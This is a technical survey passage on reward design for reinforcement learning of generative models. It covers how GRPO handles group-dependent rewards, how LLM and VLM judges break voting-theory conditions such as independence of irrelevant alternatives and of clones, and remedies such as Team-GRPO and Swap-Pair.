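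Gao and colleagues derive what GRPO does with such rewards. For a response y, define two quantities:

own(y) = the expected reward of y when the current model generates its groupmates

effect(y) = the expected total reward of those K − 1 groupmates

With an ordinary scalar reward, effect(y) is the same for every y and cancels out of the average update. When rewards depend on the group, it can vary. In the RLOO advantage, averaged over groups, the rollout's reward contributes own(y) and the subtracted mean of its groupmates' rewards contributes effect(y) / (K − 1), so the expected update follows

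own(y) − effect(y) / (K − 1)

GRPO's expected update differs only in step size. To increase the group's average reward, the update would have to follow

own(y) + effect(y)

because changing one response's probability changes its own expected reward and those of its groupmates. Without any baseline, the update follows own(y) alone. The three updates therefore give a rollout's effect on the others weights of −1/(K − 1), +1 and 0. With GRPO, a rollout gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards and loses by raising them. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament, since each rollout's payoff is its reward minus the others' average, and these payoffs add up to zero.

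### Shared gains and transfers

Many group rewards are sums over pairs, in which y receives M(y, y′) for being in a group with y′. Any such reward splits into a symmetric part, which both responses receive equally, and an antisymmetric part, which one gains and the other loses:

S(y, y′) = [M(y, y′) + M(y′, y)] / 2

A(y, y′) = [M(y, y′) − M(y′, y)] / 2

If α is the weight on a rollout's effect on its groupmates, Gao and colleagues show that the update counts the symmetric part 1 + α times and the antisymmetric part 1 − α times:

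| Update | α | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the group's average reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −1/7 | 6/7 | 8/7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A win probability is the sum of a symmetric part, which is always one half, and an antisymmetric part, which is half the margin. The signal is therefore entirely in the antisymmetric part, where one rollout's gain is another's loss. An algorithm that maximized the group's total win rate would learn nothing, because the total never changes. GRPO keeps the signal and weights it as an update without a baseline would, up to a factor that can be absorbed into the step size. Gao and colleagues also prove that the antisymmetric part makes the update a rotational field, so it is not the gradient of any objective. Training on win rates can therefore cycle, even though each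 update rewards the responses that are currently winning.

A diversity bonus is the opposite case, since two responses are equally far from each other. With groups of two, both rollouts receive the same bonus, and it cancels when GRPO compares them. In larger groups the bonus has some effect, but less than half of what it would have under the gradient of the group's average reward. For groups of size K, the fraction is (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)), which is 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight.

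Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with what it adds to the group:

advantage of k = total reward of the group − K/(K − 1) × total reward of the group without k

Suppose four rollouts give the answers X, X, X and Y, and each earns the share of its groupmates that gave a different answer. The rewards are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which total 2. Without Y, the other three would earn nothing, so Y's advantage is 2. Without one of the Xs, the remaining three would still earn 2 in total, so each X has an advantage of −2/3. RLOO gives advantages a third as large, 2/3 for Y and −2/9 for each X.

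If the bonus is symmetric and the group size K is greater than two, developers can get the same result by multiplying the bonus in GRPO or RLOO by 2(K − 1) / (K − 2). This doesn't generally work when the reward multiplies diversity by quality, because that reward also has an antisymmetric part. Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls for pairwise rewards, but it needs K extra calls per group if a judge scores the whole set at once.

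### Matching survey answers

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. If t(y) is the share of respondents who chose y, the reward was 2 × t(y) minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. The expected update follows

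2 × t(y) − (1 + α) × π(y)

With α = 1, training settles when the model's distribution matches the survey. With α = −1, the second term disappears and the most popular answer takes all the probability. The middle column below gives the predicted result for a question with answer shares of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The last column gives the measured squared error on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps:

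| Update | Predicted shares | Error on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.491 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 72.5%, 27.5%, 0%, 0% | 0.181 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 67.5%, 32.5%, 0%, 0% | 0.179 |
| No baseline | 63.3%, 33.3%, 3.3%, 0% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 0.077 |

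GRPO with groups of two made the model much worse than it was before training, and dividing by the standard deviation did not help (0.508). The developers asked for a voting rule that returns a random respondent's answer, but GRPO turned it into plurality rule, where the most common first choice always wins.

The results closely matched predictions that Gao and colleagues made before the runs, which is strong evidence for the identity. In a simpler test with four options and known rewards, all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact answer ended within 0.018 of it, measured as the summed difference in probabilities. Neither test involved cyclic preferences, so they don't show whether a language model trained on win rates would circle a lottery.

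### Varied answers to open questions

The second large experiment used NoveltyBench, which collects ten responses to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are really different. It also computes a utility score that adds up the quality of the new ones. Gao and colleagues rewarded each rollout with its quality multiplied by 1 + 2 × its average distance from its groupmates. The results are averages over three training runs:

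| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO on groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples. The Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. In a separate evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also judged Team-GRPO better on both variety and utility.

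With groups of two, raising the diversity weight made GRPO's answers less diverse. The GRPO advantage there is half the difference in quality, multiplied by one plus twice the distance between the two responses. Two equally good answers get zero advantage however different they are, and when one is weaker, distance only increases its penalty. A larger diversity weight therefore strengthens the preference for quality, especially in the most varied groups.

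GRPO produced the better first answer in both settings, by 0.53 and 0.37 points. Someone who shows users a single response and doesn't mind repetition might prefer the GRPO model, although rewarding quality alone would be a more direct way to get a better first answer.

### Choosing the weight

A weight of +1 suits rewards for a property of the whole set, such as variety, coverage of the valid answers or a match with public opinion. A weight of 0 suits rewards for beating a given set of opponents. Gao and colleagues argue that no designer would want a negative weight, since it rewards a rollout for lowering the others' rewards. For win rates alone, GRPO's negative weight is harmless because it differs from a weight of 0 only in step size.

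Combining a win rate with a diversity bonus is harder. A weight of +1 on the whole reward removes the win rate, and GRPO with groups of two removes the bonus. A weight of 0 keeps both but halves the bonus, which a developer can correct by doubling the bonus's coefficient. A developer can also compute the two advantages separately, with GRPO for the win rate and Team-GRPO for the bonus, and add them. The bonus would also help stabilize training when preferences are cyclic, because it pulls the model towards equal probabilities. However, like any fixed anchor, it would move the final mixture away from the lottery.

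## When an irrelevant response changes the result

A rollout's reward can also depend on which other responses the model sampled for the same prompt. A judge that sees all the responses in one message may change its verdict on A against B because another response is present. Even if its verdict on every pair stays the same, the rule that turns verdicts into rewards may put A and B in a different order when another response is added. Showing the judge only two responses at a time prevents the first problem but not the second.

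### Arrow's condition and Sen's condition

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a voting rule to rank A and B based only on how the voters compare A with B. Arrow considered a fixed list of candidates, with voters changing their minds about candidates other than A and B. For rewards, the natural version is that adding a rollout must not reorder the existing ones if the verdicts on them stay the same.

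Amartya Sen's condition alpha (1971) suits a listwise judge, which makes a single choice and gives no pairwise verdicts to hold fixed. It requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Adding D to A, B and C may therefore leave the winner unchanged or make D the winner, but it may not switch the winner from A to B. For a judge that returns probabilities, Luce's choice axiom is stricter, requiring the ratio of A's probability to B's to stay the same whatever else is on the list.

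When preferences form a cycle, no rule that always ranks the majority winner first in a group of two can fully meet these conditions. If adding a response never reordered the others, the three-response example would need A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of rewards can provide. Sen's condition fails too. If the rule picks A from the three, it should also pick A from A and C, but C beats A. A realistic test should therefore use only additions that are clearly irrelevant, such as a response that loses to all the others, or a covered response, meaning that some rival beats both it and everything it beats.

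### Fifty worse images

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) tests Sen's condition on judges of generated images. In its opening example, Qwen3-VL-32B picks A from three images for a prompt, and people also rank A first. Adding a fourth image, made for a different prompt, makes the same judge pick B with near certainty, even though it rates the added image 1.1 out of 10.

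The main experiment used 300 prompts from HPDv2, a dataset in which people ranked nine images for each prompt. The three best images were the contenders, and the message had a fourth place for the added image. To qualify as worse, an image had to score at least one point below both A and B when the judge rated it alone, and lose to both in both presentation orders. Chang and colleagues tried up to fifty such images with each set, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner depended on which one they added. As a control, they did the same with fifty near-copies of one worse image, made by slightly changing its compression, position and brightness.

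| Judge | Winner varies with fifty worse images | Winner varies with fifty near-copies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The added image almost never won, so nearly all the changes were from one contender to another. The result also appeared with Qwen3-VL-32B on 100 held-out prompts, where the difference was 20 points.

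Each set had fifty opportunities for a bad image to change the winner, so the difference of 22 to 31 points is not the chance that a single bad image does so. Adding one worse image to the three contenders changed the winner among them in 19% to 27% of sets, depending on the judge. Adding a near-copy did so about as often, and adding a plain grey square did so in 15% to 22% of sets. Training usually keeps the group size fixed, so swapping one worse image for another is closer to what happens in training. For the three judges with published figures, a randomly chosen worse image produced a winner other than the usual one in 7% to 9% of sets, compared with 2% to 3% for a near-copy.

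Good images made for other prompts changed the winner about as often as the worse images did, which suggests that almost any change to the message can tip a close decision. Checking that the images are worse still matters, because it establishes that each change of winner violates Sen's condition. The problem is also concentrated in close decisions. When Chang and colleagues used the images that people ranked first, fifth and ninth as contenders, the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8. The 22.4-point figure is probably the better guide to rollouts, which are usually close too.

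A related experiment also found that an input can change a model's answers just by being present. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen vision-language models whether a phrase in a sentence was figurative or literal, and told them to ignore the accompanying image. Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that contradicted it changed 19.4%. Only 37% of the labels that differed between the two images moved towards what the image showed. Average agreement with human annotators hardly changed, so an accuracy score would not show this instability, because the new errors and the new correct answers cancel out.

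### The same test inside a training group

Chang and colleagues repeated their test on groups of eight rollouts from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They kept seven rollouts fixed and varied the eighth, using only rollouts for the same prompt that lost to all seven. In 119 groups with at least ten such replacements, the judge's top-ranked rollout among the seven depended on the replacement 43.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for near-copies of one replacement. Different replacements also changed the training signal, switching the sign of the advantage for an average of 1.05 more of the seven rollouts than near-copies did.

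Image order was an even larger problem. Shuffling the same eight rollouts changed the judge's favourite in 62.5% of groups and reversed the sign of at least one advantage in 89%.

The usual remedy for order effects is to show the images in several orders and average the judge's probabilities. In the exchange test, averaging over eight orders still left a difference of 11.8 points. Averaging evens out the effects of position, but the eighth image is always present. If its presence favours B over A in every order, the average favours B too.

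On the sets with three contenders, averaging over four orders reduced the difference for Qwen3-VL-8B from 31.1 to 26.3 points. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference rose slightly, from 22.4 to 24.7 points. For this model, averaging reduced the variation among near-copies but hardly changed how often the winner depended on the choice of worse image (from 39.5% to 38.5%).

Other remedies did no better. Correcting the judge's bias towards particular answer labels left a difference of 30.8 points for the smaller judge. Blocking attention between the images, so that the model encodes each one separately, increased the difference to 110% of its original size for that judge and 191% for the larger one. The judge still reads all the encoded images when it produces its answer, so each image can still affect how it judges the others. Replacing the other images with noise stopped the changes between contenders,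 but the worse image then won in a quarter of cases.

All five judges are open models whose answer probabilities the researchers could read. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the images that had most disrupted Qwen3-VL-8B. With three tries each, these images changed Claude's usual choice in 15.8% of 120 sets, while asking the same question again changed it in 18.3% of the 60 sets where they tried this. The images clearly didn't transfer to Claude, but its answers vary too much for this test to show whether it has the same weakness.

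### Decoys and text judges

Huber and colleagues (1982) found a similar effect in people choosing between two products. Adding a decoy that was worse than one product in every respect, but not worse than the other, made the first product more popular. This is known as the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applied the same design to instruction-tuned language models, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. The effect's strength depended on exactly how the decoy compared with the other candidates, and that paper's first experiment did not find it when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer.

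Newer models still have this weakness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six conditions for rational choice, and models satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. The worst violations came from models with a severe bias towards one position or label, so position may again be part of the problem.

Chang and colleagues ran the test closest to reward modelling. They had Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best of three text answers to a question about an image. The winner depended on which worse answer they included for 45.9% of 486 questions, compared with 9.7% when they only swapped near-copies of one such answer. This 36.2-point difference is larger than any they found for images, but it comes from one fairly small judge model.

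Evidence from text-only judges is weaker. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, asked four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose the best of three answers written by different models. They kept two answers, A and B, and replaced the third, from an unrelated model, with one from a close relative of A's model. This raised the log-odds of choosing B over A by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero, though two of the judges showed a clear shift of 0.12. As with cycles, combining prompts can create the effect by itself, so the within-prompt figure matters more for training.

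Pairwise judging avoids the third response, but changes in style sway it more easily than they sway separate scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the losing response from a comparison to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Separate scoring may be more stable partly because it is coarser. When two responses were equally good by design, it gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of cases.

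### A preregistered test of a decision model

The most careful measurement of how the list of options affects a model's probabilities comes from classification. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They had it identify what a customer wanted and what a news article was about, and they fixed their hypotheses, data and analysis code before making nearly 300,000 calls.

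For each text, the researchers first offered only the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. Under Luce's axiom, this addition should not change the log-odds between the original two. Jev's answers vary from call to call, so they estimated this noise from repeated calls and removed it. They also averaged over the order of the two labels. They measured shifts only on the texts where both labels had a real chance of being chosen, about a quarter of the texts.

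Every kind of added label changed the odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.32 for ordinary labels and up to 0.52 for a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. A shift of 0.3 lowers a probability of 70% to about 63% or raises it to about 76%. For banking questions, adding an ordinary label changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of all cases, compared with 1% when Jev received the same request again.

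The shifts went in the opposite direction to the attraction effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, moving the log-odds about 0.10 towards the correct one. This is a similarity effect, in which a new option competes most with the options it resembles.

Longer lists made the distortion worse. The typical shift was 0.60 with 64 options from the same subject and 1.02 with 255 options, most of them unrelated. Accuracy barely changed with 64 options, so a long list can leave the top choice intact and still badly distort the probabilities and any rewards based on them.

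Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This nearly eliminated the shifts, but choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Other systems showed a similar pattern. A model that scores options independently had shifts of at most 0.03, while label probabilities from a general language model that saw the whole list gave shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. Jev classifies short texts, so these figures may not carry over to judging essays. The trade-off probably will, because a model that judges each response alone isn't influenced by the others but also can't compare them.

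### The same verdicts, a different order

Suppose the judge is now stable, so any problem must come from the voting rule. We can add a poor response, D, to the three-response example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D loses to A with probability 0.55, to B with probability 0.95 and to C with probability 0.80. Alternatively, we can add E, which beats A with probability 0.7 but loses to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.7.

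| Response | Average win rate | With D | With E | Majority wins | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Added response | – | 0.23 | 0.37 | – | 0 | 1 |

D loses to every other response, yet adding it moves B from a tie for last place to first under Borda's rule. Before D joined, A's win probabilities added up to 1.2 and B's to 0.9. D adds 0.55 to A's total and 0.95 to B's, so B now leads A by 1.85 to 1.75. Under Copeland's rule, the three original responses each gain one win, so they remain tied.

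Under Copeland's rule, adding E drops A from a three-way tie for first to joint last, because B and C each gain a win and A doesn't. Borda's rule also puts A third. But E seems a poor reason to demote A, because C covers E in the voting-theory sense, meaning that C beats E and also beats A, the only response E beats.

A single response has less influence in a larger group. In a group of eight, a lead of 0.10 in average win rate amounts to 0.7 wins over seven comparisons. A ninth response can overturn that lead only if the trailing response's win rate against it is at least 70 percentage points higher than the leader's. Responses with closer average win rates can still change places easily.

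Borda's rule is defensible here if the aim is to reinforce responses that do well against the current model's output, because D is then one of the opponents. D's effect on a single group is sampling noise, which averages out over many groups, but the ranking still depends on how often the model writes D. A developer who accepts that dependence has no reason to call D irrelevant, unlike one who wants the best response to win however often D appears.

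### When the maximal lottery changes

The maximal lottery assigns probability 1/3 to A, 1/6 to B and 1/2 to C, with or without D or E. Adding a response leaves a lottery optimal as long as the lottery doesn't lose to that response on average. This lottery beats D by an average margin of 0.48 and E by 0.20, so neither gets any probability.

Lanctot and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the properties of maximal lotteries, but that property must allow a covered response to change the odds between the others in some cases. Suppose E beats A with probability 0.95 and loses to B and to C with probability 0.55 each. C still covers E, but the original lottery loses to E on average because it gives A a third of the probability. The new lottery gives 1/16 to A, 9/16 to B, 3/8 to E and nothing to C. Adding E therefore changes A from twice as likely as B to one ninth as likely.

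This happens because the lottery depends on the size of each majority, which covering ignores. If every majority counts the same and there are no ties, a covered response cannot change the lottery, because the response that covers it does at least as well against every opponent, and the original lottery already avoids losing to that covering response. The drawback is that, under this equal counting, the lottery in the three-response example gives each response a probability of one third.

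### How often different rules fail

Chang and colleagues checked eleven rules on 36,900 artificial cases, each with three contenders and one added candidate, while keeping the verdicts among the contenders fixed. The table gives the share of cases in which the winner among the contenders changed, for seven of the rules:

| Rule | Added candidate loses every comparison | Covered candidate that wins at least one |
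|---|---|---|
| Cover rule | 0% | 0% |
| Copeland, ties broken by margins among the tied | 0% | 12.6% |
| Copeland, ties broken by all margins | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Merge sort | 12.0% | 18.9% |
| Knockout | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Borda, win probabilities | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, win probabilities | 20.3% | 19.6% |

These percentages depend on the artificial cases and aren't estimates of how often each rule would fail in training. When Borda's rule was applied to real pairwise verdicts from the two Qwen judges, at least one of the worse images changed the winner between contenders in 4.2% of sets for one judge and 2.3% for the other. When the same judges saw all the images together, the figure was 38.8% for both. In this experiment, then, the winner changed much more often because the judges changed their views than because of the rule. But the added images lost every comparison 99.6% of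 the time, so the experiment contains hardly any cases like E.

### Separate normalization can change the order

Normalizing several rewards separately, as GDPO does, causes a similar problem without a pairwise judge. In the earlier example with two rewards, X scored (1, 4), Y (0, 6) and Z (0, 0), and X ranked first. Suppose Z scores (0, 5) instead, while X and Y stay the same:

| Rollout | Rewards | First reward, normalized | Second reward, normalized | GDPO total | Plain sum |
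|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 4 | 1.41 | −1.22 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Y | 0, 6 | −0.71 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Z | 0, 5 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 5 |

Y is now first, although neither X's rewards nor Y's have changed. The new Z's second reward is much closer to X's and Y's, so that reward's standard deviation falls from 2.49 to 0.82. As a result, one point of the first reward is worth 1.7 points of the second instead of 5.3, which is below the 2 that X needs to stay ahead of Y.

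Ordinary GRPO ranks Y above X in both cases because Z doesn't affect either rollout's plain sum of rewards. Fixed weights therefore satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. A developer who wants the rewards to have comparable influence could divide each one by a standard deviation estimated over a large sample of prompts and held fixed within each group.

### How Swap-Pair drops covered responses

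Chang and colleagues propose Swap-Pair, which deals with both the judge and the rule. The judge sees two images at a time, in both orders. Adding the two log-odds for each image gives a margin and cancels any constant position bias. The margin between A and B can't depend on D because D is not in the message.

To select a winner, the method then applies the cover rule:

1. Remove every covered candidate, and repeat until no remaining candidate covers another.
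2. Give each survivor its Copeland score against the other survivors.
3. Break a tie by adding up each tied survivor's margins against the others in the tie. If that is also a tie, take the one that comes first in the list.

In the three-response example, no response covers another, and each has one win. The sums of log-odds are 0.98 for A, −0.44 for C and −0.54 for B, so A wins. If D or E joins, the method removes it at the first step and A still wins. Without that step, adding E would leave B and C tied on two wins, and B would win because it beats C.

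Their theorem states that adding a covered candidate never changes the winner, provided the other margins stay the same. The proof works because covered candidates can be removed in any order. Suppose C covers E, and another candidate covers C. That candidate also beats E and everything E beats, so it covers E too, and E remains covered after C is removed. One can therefore remove the new candidate first, which leaves the original set. The later steps use only the surviving candidates, so they give the original winner.

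The theorem doesn't protect the winner from every weak newcomer. Suppose A beats B and C, and a new candidate beats A but loses to B and C. No candidate covers the newcomer, because neither B nor C beats A. The newcomer can then prevent A from winning, which seems right, since its win over A provides information about A that the other comparisons did not.

### Why the training reward leaves out the cover rule

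The cover rule names a single winner, but GRPO needs a number for every rollout. Swap-Pair's training reward is therefore each rollout's Copeland score against the whole group, divided by K − 1. Chang and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee for this reward. If a new rollout loses to all K existing ones, each of them gets

new reward = (K − 1)/K × old reward + 1/K

The same formula applies to all of them, so their order and the relative sizes of the gaps do not change. In the three-response example, adding D raises all three rewards from 1/2 to 2/3.

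This guarantee fails when a covered rollout beats another rollout. With E in the group, A and E each get a reward of 1/3, while B and C each get 2/3, so training would discourage A. An irrelevant response can therefore change the result of the published training method, a weakness that the cover rule removes from selection.

Selecting a winner with the cover rule, setting it aside and repeating the process on the rest would give a full ranking. However, the guarantee then holds only if, at every stage, some remaining candidate covers the newcomer. A newcomer that A covers may form a cycle with B and C after A is set aside, and then change their order.

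### What Swap-Pair gains

To test selection, Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to pick the best of eight images for each of 256 prompts. They scored the picks with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. A score of 100% means always finding the image that HPSv2.1 rates highest, and 0% means doing no better than a random pick. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward for 200 steps, and measured how often HPSv2.1 preferred the trained model's image to the original model's:

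| How the judge compares images | Calls for a group of eight | Best-of-eight gain | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 56.2% |
| All images in one message | 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| All images, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 62.1% |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 66.4% |

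After training, Swap-Pair's win rate is 11.4 points higher than the listwise reward's, with a 95% interval from 7.3 to 15.5. The training results are averages over 16 runs, so this is much stronger evidence than in most comparisons of reward schemes. Human raters also preferred the Swap-Pair model's images to the listwise model's in 58.6% of 1,500 judgments.

Resistance to irrelevant images probably explains only part of this gain. Averaging the listwise judge over eight orders raises its win rate by 7.1 points, even though most of its sensitivity to other images remains. Order also affects pairwise comparisons. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. The system always showed the earlier rollout first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first rollout in a group to 0.376 for the last, regardless of quality.

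Counting votes in both orders removes that bias but produces ties. Most of these ties disappear when Swap-Pair adds the log-odds instead. Switching from votes to log-odds raised the training win rate from 63.2% to 66.4%, though the interval for the difference, −0.5 to 6.9 points, includes zero.

The cover rule contributed little in these tests. Picking the image with the highest Copeland score from all eight achieved 62.7% of the possible gain in selection, compared with 64.2% for the full method. The tie-break accounts for that difference, since the cover rule with random tie-breaking achieved 62.4%. Only 4.3% of the groups contained a cycle, so the rule could rarely change which image was picked. It played no part in the training results, and Chang and colleagues don't claim that it did.

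Making all 56 comparisons nearly doubles the time per training step, from 43.6 to 81.2 seconds. The extra time for the judge seems worthwhile, since training with the listwise reward for three times as many steps still gave a win rate of only 58.6%. Selection takes about 24 calls on average, because an image that beats all the others also covers them, and the method can stop as soon as it finds one. Training can't stop early because every rollout needs a score.

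## When duplicate responses change the result

The responses added in the previous section were worse than some response already in the group, but a duplicate can be as good as any response in the group. It gives the judge nothing new to evaluate, yet rules that average or count wins weight it as heavily as any other opponent.

Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 condition, independence of clones, rules out results that change because of duplicates. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) splits the condition into two parts. First, removing one clone must not change whether any candidate outside the pair wins. Second, if either clone was winning before the removal, the one that remains must win.

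Plurality voting fails independence of clones because similar candidates split the vote. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62% of voters prefer A to B. When a clone of A joins, that 62% splits into 34% and 28%, so B wins with 38% of first choices.

### Why groups contain so many copies

Language models repeat themselves even when a prompt has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the embeddings of one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2 on the same measure.

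That figure probably overstates the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. At that rate, about six rollouts in a group of eight would use the river metaphor, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

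Training can make this worse, as when GRPO reduced the variety of answers in the NoveltyBench experiment by Gao and colleagues.

### Copies in the three-response example

Suppose the model writes C several times, and the judge gives each copy the same probabilities against A and B and calls two copies a tie. The results are:

| Copies of C | Average win rate of A | of B | of each C | Copeland score of A | of B | of each C |
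|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.475 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.457 | 0.629 | 0.486 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

With three copies of C, B has the highest average win rate, even though the preferences between pairs haven't changed, because each extra copy adds 0.7 to B's total and only 0.4 to A's. Under Copeland's rule, one extra copy is enough for B to win, because B beats both copies and A loses to both. As the number of copies grows, the average win rates of A, B and C approach 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which are their rewards when C is the only reference response.

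The maximal lottery still gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 1/6. The copies of C share the remaining 1/2, and any split between them is optimal.

Ranked Pairs, another voting rule that Tideman introduced, also handles the copies, but it returns a ranking instead of a lottery. It accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C with any number of copies. However, turning the ranking into evenly spaced advantages brings the problem back in a milder form. With one C, the advantages are 2, 0 and −2. With three tied copies, A still gets 2 and each C gets −1, but B now gets 1, so it is reinforced only because C appeared more often.

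A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so copies can't change the order. They do change the size of the advantages. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) works this out for answers that are simply right or wrong. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each right rollout's advantage is

√(number of wrong rollouts / number of right rollouts)

In a group of eight rollouts, the normalized advantage of a right rollout is 1.73 if two are right and 2.65 if only one is. Replacing one of two right rollouts with a duplicate of a wrong answer therefore strengthens the update towards the remaining right one.

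### Paraphrases are harder than exact copies

A system can find and merge exact copies, but most duplicates in sampled text are paraphrases, and a judge may slightly prefer some to others. This can help the copied response instead of its rivals. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A to B, and the group gains two slightly clumsier versions of B that every voter ranks just below the original. A's expected wins are 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, and B's are 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, so B now wins under Borda's rule. If the new versions were exact copies that tied with B, A would stay ahead. *Obvious Independence of Clones* proves that adding enough of these slightly worse clones can reverse any such defeat, provided at least one voter prefers B.

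Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. A second measure is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed per voter to bring the two together. It distinguishes a voter who puts one candidate between the two from a voter who puts them at opposite ends of the ranking.

Under either measure, no rule that follows the majority when there are only two candidates can satisfy Tideman's condition once it is extended to near-clones. The proof uses three candidates. 500 voters rank them X, Y, Z, another 500 rank them Z, Y, X, and one ranks them X, Z, Y. Y and Z are perfect clones, and X and Y are clones for all but one of the 1,001 voters.

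- If X wins, Y should win when X leaves, but Z beats Y by 501 to 500.
- If Y or Z wins, the other should win when it leaves, but X beats each of them by 501 to 500.

More voters make X and Y as close to clones as one likes, and the contradiction remains.

Delemazure suggests that this result might not apply to rules that return probabilities, if adding a near-clone could change the probabilities only slightly. Maximal lotteries don't have that property. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-clone can affect the lottery however close the copy is. Suppose X beats Z by 502 votes to 501, so the lottery always picks X. If we add a paraphrase X′ that beats X and loses to Z, both by 502 to 501, the three responses form a cycle with equal majorities, and Z's probability rises from zero to one third. This can happen even when all but one of the 1,003 voters rank X and X′ next to each other.

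Picking a random voter's favourite meets the weaker condition. Removing one of two near-clones changes the winning probability of any candidate outside the pair by at most the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two. But this method requires each voter's first choice among the whole group, which pairwise probabilities don't supply, and it can pick the minority's favourite even with only two candidates.

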